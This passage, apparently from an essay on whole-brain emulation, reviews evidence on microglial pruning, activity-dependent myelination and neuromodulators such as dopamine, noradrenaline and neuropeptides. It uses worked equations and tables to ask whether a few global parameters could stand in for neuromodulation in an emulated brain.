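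Removing microglia also stops everything else they do. In an experiment described in *Unraveling Neurodevelopment*, removing them disrupted both the formation and the elimination of dendritic spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses. Wang and colleagues ran a more selective experiment that left the microglia alive and used a virus to produce CD55, a protein that blocks complement. These mice also froze more at 35 days, and their microglia contained less synaptic protein.

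The researchers then silenced the neurons that had been active during the shocks. This sped up forgetting, but not in mice that lacked microglia or produced CD55. In Science News' *Brain cells called microglia eat away mice’s memories* (2020), Yan Gu, one of the researchers, says that memories an animal rarely revisits seem easier to remove.

Science News also points out that the finding covers only fearful memory in the hippocampus. The evidence that microglia had eaten the synapses was synaptic protein inside the microglia, and some of that protein could have come from synapses that were already failing.

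The broader claim that microglia shape circuits by pruning them is now less well supported. *Typical development of synaptic and neuronal properties can proceed without microglia* found largely normal numbers of synapses in the hippocampus and sensory cortex of mice that never had microglia. *Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite pruning in developing mitral cells* lists other tests that did not support the claim and concludes that earlier studies overstated the role of microglia, although astrocytes and oligodendrocyte precursors might take over when microglia are missing. *Microglia regulate nucleus accumbens synaptic development and circuit function* found that a lack of microglia reduced the formation of excitatory synapses in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and changed how adult mice avoided threats.

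These results concern development, which an emulation of an adult brain does not need to simulate. The evidence on adult forgetting is more relevant, but it depends heavily on the experiments by Wang and colleagues. *Microglial activity during postnatal development is required for infantile amnesia in mice* also links microglia to the loss of early memories, but suggests pruning only as a possible mechanism.

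### Rules for a long run

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the remodelling of synapses and dendrites to matter for learning even in an emulation that left out new neurons. They thought simulating it would require a model of the cells' geometry but little computation compared with simulating neural activity.

For myelin, a minimal rule could use one slow variable per axon. Let *m* be the fraction of an axon's length that has myelin, and let *v*₀ and *v*₁ be the conduction speeds without and with it. The delay *d* of an axon of length *L* is then

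$$d = L\left(\frac{1-m}{v_0} + \frac{m}{v_1}\right), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{m^*(r) - m}{\tau_m}$$

where *m*\* is the fraction that the axon's recent activity *r* would eventually produce, and τₘ is a time constant of, say, 14 days. For the 10-centimetre axon with speeds of 5 and 10 metres per second, the delay is 20 − 10*m* milliseconds. Suppose the scan finds *m* = 0.2, and daily practice then raises *m*\* to 0.6.

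For synapses, the simplest rule is a daily chance of removal that falls with use. If an unused synapse has a 2% chance of disappearing each day, the two rules give:

| Length of run | Delay of the axon | Unused synapses lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 18.00 ms | 0.0002% |
| 1 day | 17.72 ms | 2% |
| 30 days | 14.47 ms | 45% |

The numbers are illustrative, but any rates that produce changes over weeks will have almost no effect over seconds. It is less certain that the effect is negligible in emulation runs of a few hours, because altered mice can begin to perform worse than normal mice on the uneven wheel within that time.

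The hard part of the myelin rule is *m*\*. If busy axons only gained myelin, practice could only make them faster, but making two inputs coincide sometimes requires slowing one down. *From synapse to sheath* reports that motor learning first makes existing sheaths retract and later adds new ones, so a realistic rule must let delays lengthen as well as shorten. A preprint of the reaching study likewise reports that oligodendrocyte production fell after the mice learned the task, and that precursors multiplied and matured later, as the memory consolidated.

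The removal rule needs a second rule that creates synapses, or the network would gradually lose its connections. It doesn't need simulated microglia unless their activity changes independently of the neurons. Ageing may cause such a change. *Global C3 lowering in adulthood protects against hippocampal dysfunction and cognitive impairment* notes that C3 rises in ageing brains, and found that lowering it in adult mice reduced synapse loss and prevented memory decline. An emulation meant to age as its original would have might therefore need a removal rate that varies with immune state.

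By the independence test, *m* is a separate state variable, because the current voltages and synaptic weights don't determine it. The scan can supply its starting value but may miss signs that new myelin is about to form. Suppose someone learns a route the day before the scan. The precursor cells that would have stabilised the memory may have begun to divide but not yet wrapped any axons, and finding them would take molecular labels as well as images of shape. If human memory depends on new myelin, as mouse memory seems to, an emulation with fixed delays could remember the route the next morning but have trouble recalling it a month later.

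## How neuromodulators change what a circuit does

A neuromodulator can change how a circuit behaves within a second, whereas new myelin takes weeks to alter the circuit's timing. Some of a neuromodulator's effects last for hours. The best-known neuromodulators are dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine. Small groups of neurons deep in the brain supply most of the first three through long, heavily branched axons. There are also more than 100 neuropeptides, and most neurons release at least one in addition to a fast transmitter such as glutamate.

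### From release to a changed neuron

*Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) describes how dopamine is released and removed in the striatum, a region involved in movement and learning. A dopamine axon has many swellings, called varicosities, that hold vesicles. When a spike arrives, calcium enters the axon and a vesicle may release a few thousand to tens of thousands of dopamine molecules. Release is about as fast as at an ordinary synapse, but only about a quarter of the varicosities have the proteins for it. The dopamine then diffuses through the fluid between cells until transporters return it to the axons.

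At a fast synapse, the receptors sit tens of nanometres from the release site, and most are ion channels that open when the transmitter binds. The whole process takes about a millisecond. When dopamine binds to its receptors, they instead activate G proteins inside the cell, which act on separate ion channels or on enzymes. G proteins activated by D2 receptors can open potassium channels within tens of milliseconds. Those activated by D1 receptors, the other main type, raise the level of cyclic AMP, an internal messenger that leads other enzymes to modify channels and synaptic proteins. These modifications can outlast the dopamine.

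In the fly model, a small change in channels can make a neuron much harder to excite. Suppose a neuromodulator opens potassium channels that pull the voltage towards −90 millivolts and increase the membrane's leak by a tenth. The neuron's resting voltage falls from −52 to about −55.5 millivolts, and its time constant shortens from 20 to about 18 milliseconds. The neuron now needs simultaneous spikes at roughly 250 excitatory synapses to fire, instead of 160, although no synapse has changed.

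Dopamine generally makes a neuron more excitable through D1 receptors and less excitable through D2 receptors, so its concentration alone doesn't determine its effect. Serotonin has 14 receptor subtypes. An emulation would therefore need data on which receptors each neuron carries, which electron microscope images of the wiring don't show.

| Signal | Time until the target responds | Distance from release to receptor | Typical duration |
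|---|---|---|---|
| Glutamate at a fast synapse | About 1 ms | Tens of nanometres | Milliseconds |
| Acetylcholine acting on dopamine axons | A few milliseconds | Unknown, but the axons rarely touch | Milliseconds |
| Dopamine acting on D2 receptors | Tens of milliseconds | Disputed: under a micrometre to several | Hundreds of milliseconds or more |
| Neuropeptides | Often seconds | Micrometres or more | Seconds to hours |

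Acetylcholine acts quickly on dopamine axons because its receptors there are ion channels. Diffusion over a micrometre takes less than a millisecond, so most neuromodulation is slow mainly because of the steps inside the receiving cell.

### How far dopamine spreads

A molecule that diffuses for a time *t* typically ends up at a distance *d* from its starting point, where

$$d = \sqrt{6Dt}$$

and *D* is the diffusion coefficient. For dopamine in brain tissue, *D* is about 320 square micrometres per second, less than half its value in water, because the molecules have to go around cells. Dopamine therefore spreads about 1.4 micrometres in a millisecond, 14 in 100 milliseconds and 44 in a second. It takes about 210 milliseconds to spread 20 micrometres.

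Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, says that a single synaptic release of dopamine can be detected up to 20 micrometres away, with a half-life of 100 milliseconds. To check that, one also needs the concentration. If a vesicle releases *N* molecules and fluid makes up a fraction α of the tissue, the concentration at distance *r* peaks at

$$C_{\text{peak}} \approx \frac{0.074\,N}{\alpha\, r^3}$$

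With *N* = 10,000 and α = 0.2, and ignoring uptake by transporters, this gives:

| Distance | Time of peak | Peak concentration | Further time to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µm | 0.5 ms | 6,100 nM | 1.1 ms |
| 4 µm | 8 ms | 96 nM | 18 ms |
| 10 µm | 52 ms | 6 nM | 110 ms |
| 20 µm | 210 ms | 0.8 nM | 450 ms |

One vesicle produces a dopamine concentration of less than 1 nanomolar 20 micrometres away. *Dopamine release, diffusion and uptake* (2020) gives 10 nanomolar as the steady concentration that would occupy half the D2 receptors, so a single release would occupy few of them at that distance. The half-life is also more than four times the roadmap's figure.

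The simulation that the roadmap cites resolves both discrepancies. It modelled 20 vesicles released at once in the midbrain and gave a half-life of several hundred milliseconds at 20 micrometres. Twenty vesicles would produce a concentration of about 15 nanomolar there, enough to activate sensitive receptors. A modeller who followed the roadmap would greatly overestimate the reach of each vesicle.

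The larger uncertainty is how much dopamine a receptor needs. Özçete and colleagues cite experiments in which D2 receptors responded only when dopamine briefly reached around 100 micromolar, 10,000 times the 10-nanomolar figure. Because the peak concentration falls with the cube of distance, a threshold that high would shrink the volume one vesicle can affect by the same factor, reducing its radius from about 8.5 micrometres to 0.4. Receptors further away would respond only when many dopamine neurons fire together and the dopamine they release overlaps.

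In *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling*, Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that dopamine signals are local. They grew neurons on a film that glows when it detects dopamine. About a third of the varicosities (swellings along the axon) in view released dopamine, and these were the ones touching the dendrites or cell bodies of other neurons. Varicosities that touched glia or nothing did not release dopamine. In mouse brain tissue, clusters of dopamine receptors also tended to lie near varicosities.

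Bulumulla and colleagues acknowledge that neurons in culture form contacts readily, so the film may exaggerate how often dopamine release depends on contact. Özçete and colleagues cite a study that found synapse-like contacts at only about 1% of dopamine varicosities in the striatum. The receptor clusters are stronger evidence because they come from intact tissue. Acetylcholine may also act fairly locally. In *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) added it to a detailed model of rat cortex. The timing of its effects matched experiments better when the model used synaptic or weak volume transmission.

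Local signalling would make emulation easier, because a scan could show many of the contacts and the emulation could treat them as slow synapses without calculating diffusion. But this wouldn't work for every substance. In one part of the rat or mouse cortex, serotonin receptors lie about 8 micrometres from the nearest varicosity on average, and nitric oxide can spread 100 to 200 micrometres.

### One ganglion, several rhythms

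The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Eve Marder and others have studied it for decades, partly because its wiring is known. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* describes its two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second and pumps and filters food, while the gastric mill rhythm repeats every 5 to 15 seconds and drives chewing. The two rhythms share neurons. In the crab *Cancer borealis*, 22 of the 26 neurons take part in one or both, according to *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*.

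The neuron with extra potassium channels shows how one can switch rhythms. Suppose it receives 200 excitatory synapses from a group of cells that fires in a fast rhythm and 300 from a group that fires in a slow one. Without the neuromodulator it needs about 160 simultaneous inputs, so it fires with both groups. With the neuromodulator it needs about 250, so it fires only with the slow group. A wiring diagram would look the same in both cases. (The real ganglion's chemical synapses are inhibitory, so the details differ.)

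Neuromodulators change much more than one potassium current in the real ganglion. The review *Dopamine* lists effects on at least four kinds of ion current, on synaptic strength and on the part of the axon where spikes begin. More than 30 substances modulate the ganglion. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) tested four of them, including serotonin, on ganglia cut off from their usual modulatory inputs. The four differed in which patterns of activity they made more likely.

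In *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015) cut off the modulatory signals that reach the crab's ganglion from other ganglia. Within 30 minutes, the pyloric rhythm slowed and the relative timing of its neurons changed.

Changing the neuromodulator changes which pattern the circuit produces, which is good evidence of specificity. The experiments use tissue in a dish, but *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* notes that circuits in the isolated stomatogastric nervous system work much as they do in the animal. A model with one fixed mixture of neuromodulators might reproduce a single rhythm well, but it would have to change the mixture to produce chewing movements only when there is food.

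An emulation that includes the right neuromodulator may still get its effect wrong. *Does Differential Receptor Distribution Underlie Variable Responses to a Neuropeptide* notes that a neuromodulator's effect can depend on what the circuit is already doing and can differ between individuals. An emulation of a particular crab would need data on that animal's receptors and ion channels, not just averages for the species.

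### A worm's neuropeptide network

Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and about 2,300 synaptic connections between them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) adds a map of neuropeptide signalling. The map links one neuron to another if the first expresses the gene for a peptide and the second expresses a receptor that the peptide strongly activates in laboratory tests. The two neurons must also have fibres in the same nerve bundle or, in a less strict version of the map, in the same region of the body.

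A network's density is the fraction of all possible links that exist. The approximate number of links in each network follows from its density:

| Network | Density | Approximate number of links |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 0.025 | 2,300 |
| Monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin | 0.024 | 2,100 |
| Neuropeptides, same nerve bundle | 0.344 | 31,000 |
| Neuropeptides, same body region | 0.443 | 40,000 |

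Only about 5% of the links in the stricter peptide network join neurons that also share a synapse. The worm dies without a pair of neurons called CAN, which have no chemical synapses but have many incoming and outgoing links in the peptide map.

The comparison is uneven, because researchers saw the synapses under a microscope but inferred the peptide links mainly from gene activity. A link means only that one neuron could signal to another. But Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues used a strict threshold for gene activity, and many receptors still have no known peptide, so the true network of possible links may be denser. Only recordings from living worms can show how many of the links matter.

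The same peptide can also have different effects depending on how long neurons release it. When a worm's touch-sensing neurons release the peptide FLP-20 briefly, the worm becomes more alert for a short time, but continual release contributes to long-term changes in its smell circuits. A model that recorded only whether the peptide was present would not reproduce this difference.

In 2012 the neurobiologist Cornelia Bargmann argued that a wiring diagram describes a set of possible circuits and that neuromodulators help determine which of them are active. The crab's ganglion fits this description well. The worm's peptide map also suggests that neurons can influence each other along routes missing from the wiring diagram. The wiring still matters a great deal. The 11 core neurons of the worm's synaptic network are all among the 25 most connected neurons in the stricter peptide network.

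### Removing a neuromodulator and putting it back

Studies of crab stomachs and worm genes provide little evidence about mammalian thought. Experiments that remove a neuromodulator in mammals and then restore it provide better evidence. If a steady level restores an ability the animal had lost, an emulation may be able to treat that neuromodulator as a constant when reproducing that ability.

In 1979, Brozoski and colleagues used a toxin to deplete dopamine in part of the prefrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys. To get food, the monkeys had to alternate between two places, remembering their last choice through a delay. They did almost as badly as monkeys that had lost that part of the cortex. Diamond (2007) describes the same result for a related task, in which the animal sees where the food is put and has to remember the place.

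L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, reversed the deficit. So did apomorphine, which activates dopamine receptors directly. The apomorphine result is more informative because the drug's level depends on the dose and not on when dopamine neurons fire. A fairly steady level therefore seems to have been enough for this task.

Unlike oxygen, prefrontal dopamine seems to do more than keep neurons working. In another experiment on monkeys, depleting it again impaired memory across a delay, but improved learning when the animals had to shift their attention from shapes to lines. One wouldn't expect a shortage of oxygen to improve performance on any task. The depletion also removed some noradrenaline and led to changes in the striatum, so the loss of dopamine may not explain the whole effect. If it does, the best dopamine level differs between tasks, and an emulation with one fixed level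 would do some of them worse than the original brain.

Zhou and Palmiter (1995) bred mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. The mice hardly moved or ate, and died within weeks of birth unless they received L-DOPA. Each injection restored movement and feeding for several hours. The mice's dopamine neurons could still package the dopamine made from L-DOPA and release it when they fired, so the treatment may have restored timed dopamine signals as well as the overall dopamine level.

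An experiment by Arvid Carlsson in the 1950s largely avoids this problem. Carlsson gave rabbits reserpine, which stops neurons from loading dopamine into vesicles, and the rabbits stopped moving. L-DOPA got them moving again while the reserpine was still acting. Because the reserpine was still keeping dopamine out of vesicles, precisely timed release can't explain much of the recovery. Basic movement therefore seems to depend more on dopamine being present than on its moment-to-moment changes. Liu, Melani and colleagues (2025) found in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions* that brief changes in dopamine in the striatum of mice were neither necessary nor sufficient to set how vigorously the animals moved a forelimb.

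Constant dopamine is less likely to suffice for learning. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, and a constant level can't convey that difference. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) describes the view that dopamine plays no part in learning as hard to defend. L-DOPA only partly corrects the learning problems caused by dopamine loss. An emulation with constant dopamine might walk and remember where food was a few seconds earlier, but it would probably learn poorly from rewards.

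The neuropeptide orexin keeps the brain awake. Most people with narcolepsy type 1 have lost nearly all the neurons that make it. They fall asleep during the day, and a strong emotion such as amusement can make their muscles suddenly go limp. Mieda and colleagues (2004) destroyed the orexin neurons in mice, which produced similar symptoms, but not in mice with a transgene that made other cells produce orexin. These mice could stay awake even though the firing of orexin neurons no longer controlled the timing of orexin release.

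In human trials, oveporexton, a drug that activates one of the two orexin receptors, improved wakefulness and reduced the attacks of muscle weakness. Its most common side effect was insomnia. An emulation could probably hold orexin constant through an afternoon's conversation, but to sleep normally it would need the level to fall at night.

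## Whether a few global parameters can stand in for neuromodulation

Treating orexin as constant over an afternoon reduces a whole chemical system to one number. Some theorists similarly give dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine one number each, which changes over time but is the same throughout the brain. This is coarse-graining, or replacing many detailed variables with a few averages that predict the same behaviour. The approach is appealing because a few small groups of neurons supply these chemicals to much of the brain. If the approximation works, a spiking network would need only a handful of extra variables.

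### Doya's four parameters

In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya matched each of the four substances to a quantity in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, an online text from Doya's institute in Okinawa, explains the scheme. The agent keeps an estimate *V* of the future reward that each action will bring. When it acts, it receives a reward *r* and reaches a new situation, where its next action has the value *V*′. It then corrects its estimate:

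$$\delta = r + \gamma V' - V, \qquad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\delta$$

It chooses action *i* with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta V_j}}$$

In Doya's scheme, dopamine carries δ, the reward prediction error. Serotonin sets the discount factor γ, which determines how much a delayed reward counts. Noradrenaline sets β, and a higher β makes choices less random. Acetylcholine sets the learning rate α.

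Changing only γ and β can make an agent impulsive, erratic or patient. If the agent can have 4 drops of juice now or 10 drops after ten steps, a γ of 0.9 makes the delayed juice worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 drops, so the agent favors taking the juice now. With γ at 0.95, the delayed juice is worth about 6 drops, so the agent favors waiting. At that γ, an agent with β at 0.1 waits only 55% of the time, while one with β at 2 waits 98% of the time.

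Some experiments fit the scheme. The OIST chapter cites recordings in which serotonin neurons fired more while rats waited for food or water, and work from several laboratories in which activating these neurons promoted waiting. There is less support for the one-to-one matching of neuromodulators to parameters. *Modulators of decision making* (Doya, 2008) lists studies in which dopamine and noradrenaline, as well as serotonin, affected choices about delayed rewards. A later model links serotonin to the learning rate, and *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* describes a growing literature implicating dopamine and noradrenaline in adjusting it too.

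These overlaps don't rule out coarse-graining. If all four substances influenced all four quantities, a modeller would need 16 fixed numbers to describe the influences, but would still only have to track the levels of the four substances.

### Changing a neuron's gain

Doya's parameters belong to an abstract agent, and a spiking network has no β to adjust. Gain models come closer to real neurons. They represent a neuromodulator as a change in the slope of the curve that relates input to output. Shine, Aburn and colleagues (2018), in *The modulation of neural gain facilitates a transition between functional segregation*, use the curve

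$$S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sigma (V - m)}}$$

where *V* is now the average voltage of a brain region, *S* is the region's output, *m* is the centre of the curve and σ is the gain. The slope at the centre is σ/4. With σ at 0.5, voltages two units below and above the centre give outputs of 0.27 and 0.73. With σ at 1, they give 0.12 and 0.88, so higher gain widens the difference between weak and strong inputs.

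For a choice between two actions, Doya's rule reduces to the same curve, with the difference in value as the input and β as the gain. Raising the gain of neurons that compare two options could therefore make an animal's choices less random.

Shine and colleagues simulated 76 regions, connected according to a map of the macaque brain, and gave them all the same gain. As the gain rose, the regions switched abruptly from poorly synchronised activity to strong shared rhythms, and the network became more integrated. The most connected regions responded most strongly near the switch. This helps the case for using global parameters, because it shows that a modulator could affect regions unequally even if its level were the same everywhere. But because the switch is abrupt, a small error in the gain near that point could put the whole emulated brain in the wrong state.

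Aston-Jones and Cohen proposed in 2005 that noradrenaline adjusts gain to suit the task. Shine and colleagues say that equating noradrenaline directly with gain is probably an oversimplification. One difficulty is that noradrenaline's effect seems to depend on timing. The locus coeruleus is the brainstem nucleus that supplies noradrenaline. According to the OIST chapter, researchers have linked brief bursts of firing there to choosing the best option known so far, and sustained firing to exploring others.

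Joshi, Gold and Rich (2022), in *Context-dependent relationships between locus coeruleus firing patterns and coordinated neural activity*, found a similar contrast in awake monkeys. The firing of pairs of neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex tended to be less correlated when ongoing activity in the locus coeruleus rose, but became more correlated when an outside event triggered a brief response in the locus coeruleus. A model would need at least two numbers for noradrenaline, one for its background level and one for its bursts.

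Arousal may also be a poor proxy for noradrenaline. Researchers often use pupil size as an indirect measure of both. *Arousal elicits a brain-wide hemodynamic wave independent of locus coeruleus noradrenergic tone* (2026) reports a wave of blood-flow changes that crosses the mouse brain whenever arousal rises. Sustained increases or decreases in locus coeruleus activity changed the strength of the blood-flow signals but left the dynamics linked to arousal largely intact. The brain may have a global arousal variable that noradrenaline doesn't control.

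### Dopamine neurons with different signals

A single number for dopamine works best if dopamine neurons all carry the same signal. *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons* (Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from 303 of these neurons in 20 mice that ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. Towers appeared on both sides of the corridor, and a mouse received water if it turned towards the side with more of them.

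At the end of the maze, 77% of the neurons responded to the reward. Their responses varied more on the way there, when about 45% responded to the mouse's movement, 30% to its position, 25% to the towers and 31% to whether the previous trial had brought a reward. Some neurons responded to more than one of these. The neurons fell into five groups according to which variable affected them most, and neighbouring neurons were more likely to belong to the same group.

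The neurons also shared a good deal of activity that the task didn't explain. A model based on the mouse's behaviour accounted for about 26% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Adding the shared activity of other neurons recorded at the same time raised this to 51%. Dopamine neurons therefore share a signal, at least within the small area that each recording covered, but a model with only that signal would lose much of the information they carry before the reward.

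*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* also found varied responses among 52 neurons, but no clear relation between a neuron's response and its location. Its simpler task may explain the difference. A modeller could use one number for each group of neighbouring neurons if they carry the same signal, but may have to follow individual axons if neurons with different signals are mixed together.

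Dopamine can also vary across the area that receives it. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Study finds systematic wave-like pattern of dopamine’s signaling in reward-based learning* (2021) reports that Arif Hamid and colleagues saw waves of dopamine cross the mouse striatum. When a mouse had to work for a reward, dopamine built up in one part of the striatum during the effort, and the reward triggered a wave that started there. When the same events happened regardless of what the mouse did, the build-up and the wave went the opposite way, and the mouse stopped working. Hamid and colleagues propose that the pattern gives credit to whichever part of the striatum helped earn the reward.

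Two dopamine waves that cross the striatum in opposite directions can have the same average level at every moment. A model that tracked only the average would lose the information about whether the mouse was in control. Adding a few numbers, such as each wave's direction, speed and height, could recover it, and the model would still be coarse-grained. The evidence that direction matters for learning comes from correlations and a computational model. A stronger test would be to reverse the wave artificially and see whether the mouse misjudged its control.

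### Small groups of noradrenaline neurons

In *Distinct ensembles in the noradrenergic locus coeruleus*, Noei, Zouridis and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in the locus coeruleus of anaesthetised rats fired in groups that were mostly active at different times. Neuroscientists had traditionally thought that these neurons fired together. A rat has only about 1,600 of them, packed so closely that even a weak electrical pulse activates many at once and puts the cortex into a single aroused state. The researchers instead recorded spontaneous activity, in 15 rats. Among 285 neurons they found 146 overlapping groups, which were typically active for about a tenth of a second. The average group contained about a quarter of the neurons recorded in that animal.

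Different groups were active during different patterns of cortical rhythm, so the single aroused state may partly be a product of artificial stimulation. But the rats were unconscious, and the recordings don't show that the groups caused the cortical patterns.

*Modular organization of the brainstem noradrenaline system coordinates opposing learning states* reports that, in rats, noradrenaline neurons that project to the amygdala promoted learning from unpleasant events, while a separate group that projects to the medial prefrontal cortex extinguished the learned responses. An emulation with one noradrenaline level for the whole brain would promote the learning and extinction of a fear at the same time.

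### Two modulators and three cell types

A small example shows when two numbers are enough. Let *d* be the level of dopamine and *a* the level of acetylcholine, each between 0 and 1. The network has three types of neuron with different receptors, and Δ is the resulting change in each type's voltage, in millivolts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta_1\\ \Delta_2\\ \Delta_3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ -2 & 1\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}d\\ a\end{pmatrix}$$

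Dopamine makes type 1 easier to excite and type 2 harder, as it generally does through D1 and D2 receptors respectively. Acetylcholine excites types 2 and 3. If *d* is 0.5 and *a* is 1, type 1 rises by 1 millivolt, type 2 does not change and type 3 rises by 3 millivolts. Even in a network of a million neurons, those two levels would determine the change in every neuron, provided that the levels are the same everywhere and the modeller knows the six numbers in the receptor matrix.

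A single parameter for overall excitability would fail even in this simple case. With equal numbers of types 1 and 2, dopamine's effects on them cancel out in the average, so dopamine would have no effect in the model.

Now suppose that dopamine can differ between the left and right halves of the network, and that there is no acetylcholine. The type 1 neurons on both sides receive an input that raises their voltage by 5.5 millivolts, but as in the fly model, they need a rise of 7 millivolts to fire.

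| Dopamine on the left | Dopamine on the right | Average | Voltage reached, left and right | Type 1 neurons that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 and 6.5 mV | None |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 and 5.5 mV | Left |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 and 7.5 mV | Right |

The average is the same in each row, so a model with one dopamine level predicts no response in any of them. The real network would respond on the left, on the right or not at all. If each side controlled a movement, the model would miss both movements.

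Release doesn't have to be uniform for two numbers to work. If the left side always received three times as much dopamine as the right, the modeller could multiply one changing level by a fixed map. For a neuron of type *i* at position *x*, the change would be

$$\Delta_i(x,t) = \sum_j R_{ij}\, s_j(x)\, u_j(t)$$

where *R* is the receptor matrix, *s*ⱼ is the fixed map for modulator *j* and *u*ⱼ is its level over time. The approximation breaks down when the map itself changes, as it does when a dopamine wave reverses direction. If release can vary independently in *K* places, two modulators need 2*K* numbers.

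The formula also assumes that the modulators' effects add up. The fly astrocytes described earlier responded to dopamine only after tyramine arrived. A fixed matrix can't represent that, because dopamine's entry would have to depend on the tyramine level.

### Receptor maps and cell classes

Some models of the human brain combine a single drug level with a map of the drug's receptors. *From neurotransmitters to networks* describes how Deco and colleagues did this for LSD, which activates serotonin receptors. They built a model that approximated brain scans of people who had taken a placebo, then adjusted the gain in each region according to its density of 5-HT2A receptors, measured with PET. Using the 5-HT2A map matched scans of people on LSD better than using maps of three other serotonin receptors or the serotonin transporter. The 5-HT1A map did nearly as well, however, so either both receptors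 matter or the scans can't easily distinguish them.

In *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD*, Burt and colleagues based their map on gene activity. Their model reproduced the pattern of LSD's effects across the cortex. When fitted to individual people, it also captured differences in their responses related to their altered states of consciousness.

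LSD is a good candidate for modelling with a few global parameters. The drug arrives in the blood, so its level is probably fairly even across the brain, and its effects differ between regions mostly because their receptors and wiring differ. Hormones may suit the same approach. The brain's own serotonin comes from axons that can be active in one place and inactive in another, so a model that works for LSD could still fail for serotonin.

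*In vivo mapping of pharmacologically induced functional reorganization* uses PET maps of 19 receptors and transporters, drawn from more than 1,200 people. An emulation of one person would need a map of that person's receptors, and a regional map doesn't show which types of neuron carry them. *Cholinergic neuromodulation of inhibitory interneurons facilitates functional integration in whole-brain models* partly addresses the second problem by modelling acetylcholine's effect on one class of neuron.

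Colangelo and colleagues built a more detailed model of a small patch of cortex from two-week-old rats. They measured the density of modulatory fibres in each layer, then added conductances that raised or lowered the simulated neurons' voltage to match experimental findings. Acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin all broke up slow synchronised rhythms in the model, but serotonin also started a faster one, the theta rhythm. A single arousal parameter might capture the shared effect, but it would miss serotonin's effect on theta.

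The model leaves the neurons' own ion channels unchanged. It also omits the chemical signalling inside neurons, because there is too little data on how that signalling differs between cell types. It can therefore represent brief voltage changes better than changes to synaptic proteins that persist after the dopamine is gone.

At a coarser level, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* reviews mean-field models, which replace each population of neurons with its average activity but keep some receptor properties adjustable. Changing how long certain synaptic currents last and how quickly neurons tire can shift such a model from activity like wakefulness to activity like anaesthesia or deep sleep. These models assume that the neurons within a population are alike, so a modeller would have to put types 1 and 2 from the example in separate populations.

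The simpler whole-brain models track average activity but not changes in the correlations among neurons. Joshi and colleagues found that, in monkeys, the changes in correlation that accompanied locus coeruleus activity were largely independent of the cortical neurons' firing rates. A model that tracked only average rates would miss these changes even if it had the right noradrenaline level.

### Neurons that match until a modulator arrives

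We might find the receptor matrix by recording a brain's normal activity and adjusting the model until it reproduces that activity. This can fail even for a single neuron. A neuron's resting voltage is the average of the voltages its open channels pull it towards, weighted by the conductance of each kind of channel. The two neurons below have different channels but the same resting voltage and the same total conductance.

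| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance of channels that pull towards −90 mV (potassium) | 1 | 4 |
| Conductance of channels that pull towards −14 mV (mixed ions) | 1 | 4 |
| Conductance of channels that pull towards −52 mV (chloride) | 8 | 2 |
| Resting voltage | −52 mV | −52 mV |
| Resting voltage after half the potassium channels close | −50 mV | −42.5 mV |

If both neurons follow the fly model's equations, they produce the same spikes for any input, so nobody could tell them apart by recording their normal activity. If a neuromodulator then closes half of each neuron's potassium channels, neuron A becomes slightly easier to excite but stays silent without input. Neuron B's resting voltage rises above the firing threshold of −45 millivolts, and it begins to fire without input.

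Eve Marder's group has studied this problem in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion. Animals with similar rhythms can have quite different mixtures of ion channels and synaptic strengths, and may therefore respond differently to the same modulator. Whole-brain models also have this problem, because matching large-scale activity doesn't identify a unique molecular cause (*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*). Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, and they call for experiments that disturb neurons and measure the response.

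An experimenter could distinguish neurons A and B by applying the modulator and recording again. Nobody can do that to a dead brain, so a scan would have to identify the channels and receptors directly. Tests on similar living cells could help, but they would miss differences between individuals.

### Tasks for which global parameters are enough

Coarse-graining is most promising for slow changes that affect much of the brain at once, such as falling asleep or responding to a drug in the blood. Even then, the model must specify how each type of neuron responds. A constant neuromodulator level may be enough for a short task that involves little learning. This seemed to be the case when apomorphine restored monkeys' memory across a delay.

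A single changing number could plausibly stand in for dopamine in simple reward learning, because most dopamine neurons responded to the reward when animals ran the maze. The approximation looks much weaker when an animal has to work out whether its own actions earned the reward, or when it learns a fear in one setting and unlearns it in another. In those tasks the brain seems to use differences in where it releases the modulator.

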